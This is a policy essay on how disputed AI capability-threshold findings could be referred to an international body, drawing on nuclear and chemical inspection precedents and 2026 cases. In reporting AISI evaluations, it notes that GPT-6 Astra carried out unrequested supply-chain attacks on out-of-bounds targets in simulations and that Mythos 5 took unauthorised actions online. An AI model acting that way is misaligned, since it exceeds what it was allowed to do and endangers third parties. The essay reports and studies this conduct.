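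The Board has called for urgent action in these terms at least twice. In February 1993 it told North Korea to admit inspectors to two sites. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the Board reported it to the Security Council. On May 11, 75 days after the Board's demand, the Council called on North Korea to comply, but inspectors did not get into the sites. The Board used the same wording in November 2022, when it told Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared locations. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations.

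The Board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. No arbitration under paragraph 22 is publicly known. A demand can take legal effect immediately and still fail if the state refuses to comply.

### The chemical weapons precedent

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The requesting state and the inspected state cannot vote. An abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection go ahead, because the threshold is a share of all members.

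The inspected state must give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers or limiting inspectors to a sample of rooms they choose. Inspectors normally have up to 84 hours on site. If they arrive one day after the request and both sides use all the time allowed, the inspection ends about nine days after the request.

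No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one publicly accuses another, may have to reveal intelligence, and risks an inspection that finds nothing. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the convention's inspectors to come and help identify the poison, but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

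An AI procedure that required one government to accuse another might also go unused. Under a better procedure, a dispute would go to the international body automatically if the national panel failed to reach a decision.

### How a referral could work

No government has adopted a procedure for referring a disputed AI finding, but the nuclear and chemical treaties suggest what one might contain.

The state where the developer is based should not be the only party able to refer a dispute, because it could protect a favoured company by doing nothing. The developer may need to appeal against its own government, as Anthropic did in June. Nuclear operators have no such right under safeguards agreements, but companies do bring claims against governments under investment treaties. Other states could catch cases where a developer and its government quietly agreed to drop a worrying result. They might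 also use referrals to delay a rival or learn its secrets, so the body should be able to reject abusive requests and charge the states that make them for the cost.

The body would first need a file containing the two sides' joint statement, the text of the threshold, the re-test plan and scores, and the panel's votes and reasons. In the invented example, the file would be enough, because both sides accept the re-test scores and disagree only about whether the threshold allows a second attempt. The host state would therefore not have to give foreigners access to the model. If the two sides disputed the measurement, inspectors would need to test the frozen checkpoint, preferably on the developer's servers.

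Ten business days should be enough for a ruling based on the written record, and twenty if the inspectors have to run a test. National testers should have to notify the body when a formal dispute begins, so its staff can prepare during the earlier stages.

Independent experts should make the ruling, and the member states should be able to overturn it only by a three-quarters vote of all members. In a network of ten institutes, that would take eight votes. The host state's institute should not vote, because it made one of the disputed findings, so eight of the other nine would have to agree. This would prevent a small group of states from overturning a ruling, but it would also make bad rulings hard to overturn, so either side should be able to reopen a case with new evidence.

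| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical challenge inspection | Proposed AI referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The IAEA's director general, by reporting to the Board | Any member state | Automatic after a deadlock; otherwise the developer, its government or another state |
| While the case is pending | The Board can demand urgent action | The inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it | The national interim rule continues |
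| Time limit | None in paragraphs 18 or 19 | 12 hours to stop it; access within 108 hours of arrival | 10 business days on the file, 20 with a test |
| Decision rule | Majority of states voting | Three-quarters of all members to stop it | Experts rule; three-quarters of all members to overturn |
| Known use | At least two urgent demands; six states found in non-compliance | None | Does not exist |

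A ruling that a model had crossed the threshold would bind the host state, which would then have to make the developer meet the duties that come with crossing it. The United States would have to change its law before it could do this.

Other states would also want proof that training had stopped. As a last resort for states that do not trust electronic monitoring, Barnett suggests switching off the chips and letting inspectors from rival states confirm it. Inspectors could check this more easily than a claim about a model's abilities. The shutdown would be expensive because the chips could not serve customers either.

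If a host state ignored a ruling, reporting the state to the UN Security Council, the IAEA's last resort, would be of little use. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, and most leading AI developers are based in one or the other. Other governments could still restrict the model in their own markets, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

### Whether the host state would let outsiders see the model

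Events in 2026 show how easily a host state can keep a model from foreign testers, even those of a close ally. On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to the UK's AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

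Anthropic's restriction does not fully explain why it left AISI out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Mythos 5 was also limited to selected American organisations, yet AISI was allowed to test it. AISI had reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions on the live internet only weeks earlier, but there is no public evidence that this report led to the exclusion.

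Later in September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official explained that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official also said the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

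The security reason is plausible, because a model that can find unknown software flaws gives its first users a head start, and a government may want to repair its own systems before others have access. The claim of a consistent policy is harder to assess. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, which fits the policy only if US agencies had tested it first.

The British government played down the request's effect and stressed that it was working closely with Washington. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day Narayan announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on another's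 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

Britain therefore regained access through lobbying, and the United States could withdraw it again. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the American review of new models as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of export controls. That threat might also deter a developer that wanted an international body to examine its model. A government that asked Britain to wait would be even less willing to let in inspectors from a body that included China.

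A treaty could reduce this problem by giving the body a right of access, so that it wouldn't have to rely on each government's goodwill. The United States might accept such a right if it also applied to Chinese developers. The Straits Times reports that Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous", and an international body could be American officials' only way to have such a model examined. China would have a similar interest in having American models examined. Neither government has offered such an exchange.

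LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" between the two sides and to make common standards for advanced AI the main focus of its G20 presidency. Common standards would make a ruling easier to reach, but Britain's dependence on American models limits how hard it can push for them.

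### Leaks, slowness and bloc voting

Governments have good reason to worry that inspectors might pass on what they learn. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. An inspector who can query an unreleased model could learn a great deal about it, and one who sees the test tasks could help a developer train for them.

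The body can limit the exposure of sensitive information by ruling on the written file whenever possible. When it needs a test, inspectors could submit the tasks through a closed system that returns only scores and selected transcripts, and both sides could agree on a list of inspectors beforehand. An inspector from a rival state could then confirm a score without seeing the model's weights. The host state could still argue that the scores reveal too much about its military abilities, so a treaty might have to exclude some classified models.

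An international ruling would also arrive late. If a re-test takes 20 business days, a national panel ten and the international body ten more, the dispute lasts about eight weeks. If algorithms improve at the rates Barnett cites, the same computing power would do 18 to 87 percent more work by the end. An international stage is therefore useful only if the interim rule can hold for that long. The body could save time by receiving the national panel's file as it grows and considering what the threshold means while technical staff are still testing the model.

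States may also vote in their allies' favor regardless of the evidence. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. The resolution passed because abstentions do not count. If it had needed two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, it would have failed. In an AI dispute, allies of the host state could abstain to avoid offending it, so the rule on abstentions might matter more than how many states openly sided with the host.

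Letting experts' rulings stand unless states vote to overturn them makes it harder for a bloc to control the outcome, but states can still obstruct a body by refusing to appoint anyone to it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts rulings unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019. An AI treaty should therefore let experts stay in office until their replacements arrive, or let an outside official fill empty seats after a fixed time.

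## When the developer says the threshold is crossed and the testers disagree

Suppose the scores in the invented example are reversed. The developer reports 62 successes on 100 tasks and concludes that its model has crossed the threshold of 50, while the institute reports 41 and concludes that it has not. The developer's own training does not need an interim rule, because a company can stop whenever it likes and no institute can make it continue.

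The disagreement matters when the developer's finding affects other people. A law might require rivals with similar models to stop too, or the finding might trigger public duties, such as emergency work by security agencies. It can also limit who may use a model, as when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. If the finding is wrong, rivals lose time needlessly and many defenders go without a tool they could safely have used.

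### How likely the developer is to be right

With the 1,000 models and error rates used in the discussion of holds, the developer reports a crossing and the institute denies it for 24 models that have crossed the threshold (200 × 0.6 × 0.2) and 72 that have not (800 × 0.1 × 0.9). The developer is right in 24 of these 96 cases, or 25 percent. When the institute reports a crossing and the developer denies it, the institute is right in 47 percent of cases.

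The developer does worse only because the example assumes the institute is the better tester. With the two detection rates swapped, the developer is right 47 percent of the time. Real institutes often have less time, less access and weaker elicitation than the company that built the model. They may also never see the model if it is internal, as was the Claude research model behind Anthropic's cryptography papers in November. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

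But a developer may also exaggerate. If its false alarm rate were 30 percent, the institute would correctly reject its claim of a crossing for 216 models instead of 72. The developer would then be right in only 24 of 240 such disagreements, or 10 percent.

### Why a developer might exaggerate

A frightening finding is good publicity for a company that sells powerful models. It can also support rules that only large companies can afford. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a deliberate slowdown and a narrow antitrust waiver to let rivals discuss it. Ferguson was giving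 a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Later that month he accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal. Cohere competes with Anthropic, so Gomez has an interest too. Both men were criticising lobbying, and their complaints are weak evidence that any company has inflated a test result. A company that profits from a warning can also sincerely believe it.

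In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned that frontier models would transform hacking within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the agencies cited no secret sources. They may have relied partly on what developers had told them, but they had no product to sell.

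Fear of liability gives developers another reason to report a crossing early, because a missed crossing would look worse in court than a needless warning. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI, and a public interest law group sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, of which Ferguson is a vice chair, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra Critical before either case, so the cases cannot explain that rating, but they may influence later ones.

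### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said its scaling policy did not require this limited release, so the announcement was a claim about the model's abilities, not a finding that it had crossed a threshold.

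Critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's ability in order to sell it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that people had checked only 198 of the flaw reports by hand. According to Anthropic, the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of those cases. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but outsiders could not check whether the sample was representative, because almost all the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not safely publish them.

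AISLE, a security company, gave other models the code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Small, cheap models recognised several of them, and all eight models it tried found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading example. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in much larger programs. The experiment shows that recognising these flaws is easier than Anthropic's announcement suggested, but not that small models could have found them unaided.

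UK AISI provided the best independent check. It tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

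This result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but it doesn't test the claim about thousands of unknown flaws. Anthropic and AISI have no open disagreement on record about the result.

Three successes in ten attempts also leaves the true success rate uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate is 30 percent, a tester with time for only three attempts would see no successes about 34 percent of the time (0.7³). That tester could honestly report that the model cannot finish the range, contradicting a developer that was right.

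Rivals can also catch up quickly. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, too close to Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 to show that either model was better. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's evidence had justified a legal duty to restrict Mythos Preview, the same duty would probably have applied to OpenAI.

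### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical under its own framework, so a government tester could have disputed the rating, but none has done so publicly. On September 28, AISI reported on a version of Astra it had tested before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In simulations, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software it relies on) in 29.2 percent of runs, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent.

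AISI measured how often Astra attacked without instructions, while the Critical threshold is about what a model can do against hardened real systems. AISI's result shows that Astra could complete a serious attack in a simulation, which is consistent with OpenAI's rating but doesn't confirm it.

The US testing centre no longer publishes its assessments and has not commented publicly on the rating, so outsiders cannot tell whether its testers agreed with OpenAI.

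Publicity alone is a poor explanation for OpenAI's behaviour. The company delayed its largest training run in August and, as Walker reports, halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor results in safety tests. If it had wanted only attention, it could have announced the danger without doing either.

### The cryptography papers

Rumours spread on the last weekend of November that an American AI company had broken RSA-2048, an encryption method that banks and websites depend on. No company had publicly claimed this, according to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Elon Musk said he had heard the rumour from a few people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into it.

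The rumour may have exaggerated a smaller, real event. In September an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help break an RSA challenge with a much shorter, 896-bit key. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and it produced no faster way to attack modern encryption.

Anthropic made its actual announcement on November 30, in four papers about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions that some newer encryption relies on. One paper described a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

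The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems. But Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the two standards efficient. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that structure.

Outside experts agreed with this assessment. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a review group of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes in use, the new method would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. Three researchers who had read the paper told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical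 way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

The US government issued two statements on December 2. The NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA alone called the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". According to CNA, the White House said on December 3 that officials and the companies in its AI accord had together "reiterated" the milder assessment.

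ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented the two statements as a disagreement within the government. Steve Povolny, an executive at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the statements were "answering different questions". The joint statement was about attacks today, while the NSA was worried about adversaries who store encrypted data now to read it years later. Povolny's explanation fits both texts and means the NSA could sign both without contradicting itself.

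Anthropic and the government therefore agreed that there was no immediate danger. The government's assessment was less independent than it looked, though, because the agencies made it "in consultation with" the companies. The NSA also referred to discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" without naming them, so it is unclear whether it meant only Anthropic's four papers. Two members of Congress had asked on November 30 for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies.

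Some critics blamed Anthropic for the scare anyway. Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency infrastructure firm Helius, called the papers a "nothingburger" before and after he could read them. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft and thought the research very significant, asked why outsiders like him had to reassure people that major cryptocurrencies were unaffected. Kobeissi's complaint is stronger because, although Anthropic had not overstated its result, a short statement that weekend listing the safe systems would have prevented much of the alarm.

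### What it costs to hold alone

A developer that declares the threshold crossed and stops may lose its lead to companies that keep training. Its hold also prevents less harm, because rivals may soon build similar models. The break-even probability of about 5 percent, for harm 20 times as large as the loss from a needless hold, assumed that the hold prevents all of that harm. If the hold prevents only a quarter of it, the break-even rises to about 17 percent, and if it prevents a tenth, to 33 percent. The developer in the reversed example, with a 25 percent chance of being right, should hold if doing so prevents all or a quarter of the harm, and continue if it prevents only a tenth.

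Anthropic gave much the same reason when it weakened its pause pledge in February 2026, making its firmest promises to delay depend on what its competitors do. Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

The reasoning is sound when rivals are close, but Anthropic itself judges whether they are, and a company that wants to continue can usually find a competitor to justify doing so. The change also makes Anthropic's own findings less useful, because declaring that its model has crossed the automated-research threshold might not slow anyone, including Anthropic.

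A longer hold gives competitors more time to catch up. An eight-week hold would use up about a quarter of the eight-month lead over DeepSeek that CAISI measured in April, but it could erase a lead over another American company. OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a developer will sometimes hold alone when the pause is short.

Amodei's proposed antitrust waiver was meant to let companies share the burden of slowing down. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the leading companies could discuss safety without one, and several antitrust experts pointed out that American authorities already allow companies to share cybersecurity information. But agreeing to train more slowly goes further, because competitors would jointly limit what they produce. Government testing of every leading model would avoid this problem, because each company would stop in response to a public finding about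 its own model. The White House accord does not provide for such testing.

### Rules for the reverse dispute

No law tells developers and institutes what to do in this situation, so any rule is a proposal. Three rules answer different parts of the problem:

| Rule | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's finding binds only its own model until an institute confirms it | Protects rivals and the public from a false alarm | A correct warning may slow only the company that gave it |
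| The finding triggers a fast institute test of rivals' models | Shows whether rivals should share the duties | A company could use it to burden competitors |
| An unconfirmed finding carries no penalty, but the developer must disclose its evidence | Encourages honest warnings and lets others check them | Some evidence is dangerous or secret |

A workable interim rule would require the developer to apply its own duties at once. Within perhaps ten business days, the institute would test the other leading developers' latest models on sealed tasks, with the same elicitation budget for each. Rivals could keep training but would have to save a frozen checkpoint. If the institute found that a rival's model had crossed the threshold, that rival could dispute the finding through the usual process. Britain and the United States would both need new legislation to require this.

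The pass rule would protect rivals against most wrongful stops. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent on 100 tasks would count as past the threshold less than 1 percent of the time. But its score would fall inside the guard band about three quarters of the time, so a company could use a weak finding to put competitors through a second round of tests. The institute could limit this by refusing to test rivals again on the same threshold unless the company brought new evidence.

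Because a success is stronger evidence than a failure, the institute should start by repeating the developer's successful runs with the same checkpoint and set-up. It can then check them for leaked tasks, shortcuts and grading errors. If the successes hold up, the institute should accept that its own test was too weak. If they don't, it should explain which ones failed and why.

A developer could disclose evidence to an institute without publishing it. Before its July release of an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, Anthropic sent the attack to the scheme's designers, consulted academics and gave the US government an advance copy. An institute could receive evidence about unpatched flaws in the same way, but it would need to protect the files well. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves were at or just below the third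 of five levels on a scale of security against attackers, though Reuters could not verify the report.

Fining developers for findings that turn out to be wrong would be a mistake, because some would wait for certainty before warning anyone. FTC Chairman Ferguson said in August that the agency's AI work had focused on marketing that promises more than a product delivers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The law could leave deceptive marketing to the FTC and reserve new penalties for developers that falsify or withhold their evidence.

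A developer may keep restricting which customers can use a model after the institute finds that the model has not crossed the threshold, so these restrictions need a separate rule. The developer could still choose its customers, but it should publish its criteria for access and apply them equally to a competitor's security staff. If it cites the threshold as its reason, it should also disclose the institute's contrary finding. If the developer wants to lift the restrictions or resume training, it should be able to rely on the institute's finding without waiting for a joint panel, since neither side would then be claiming that the model had crossed the threshold.
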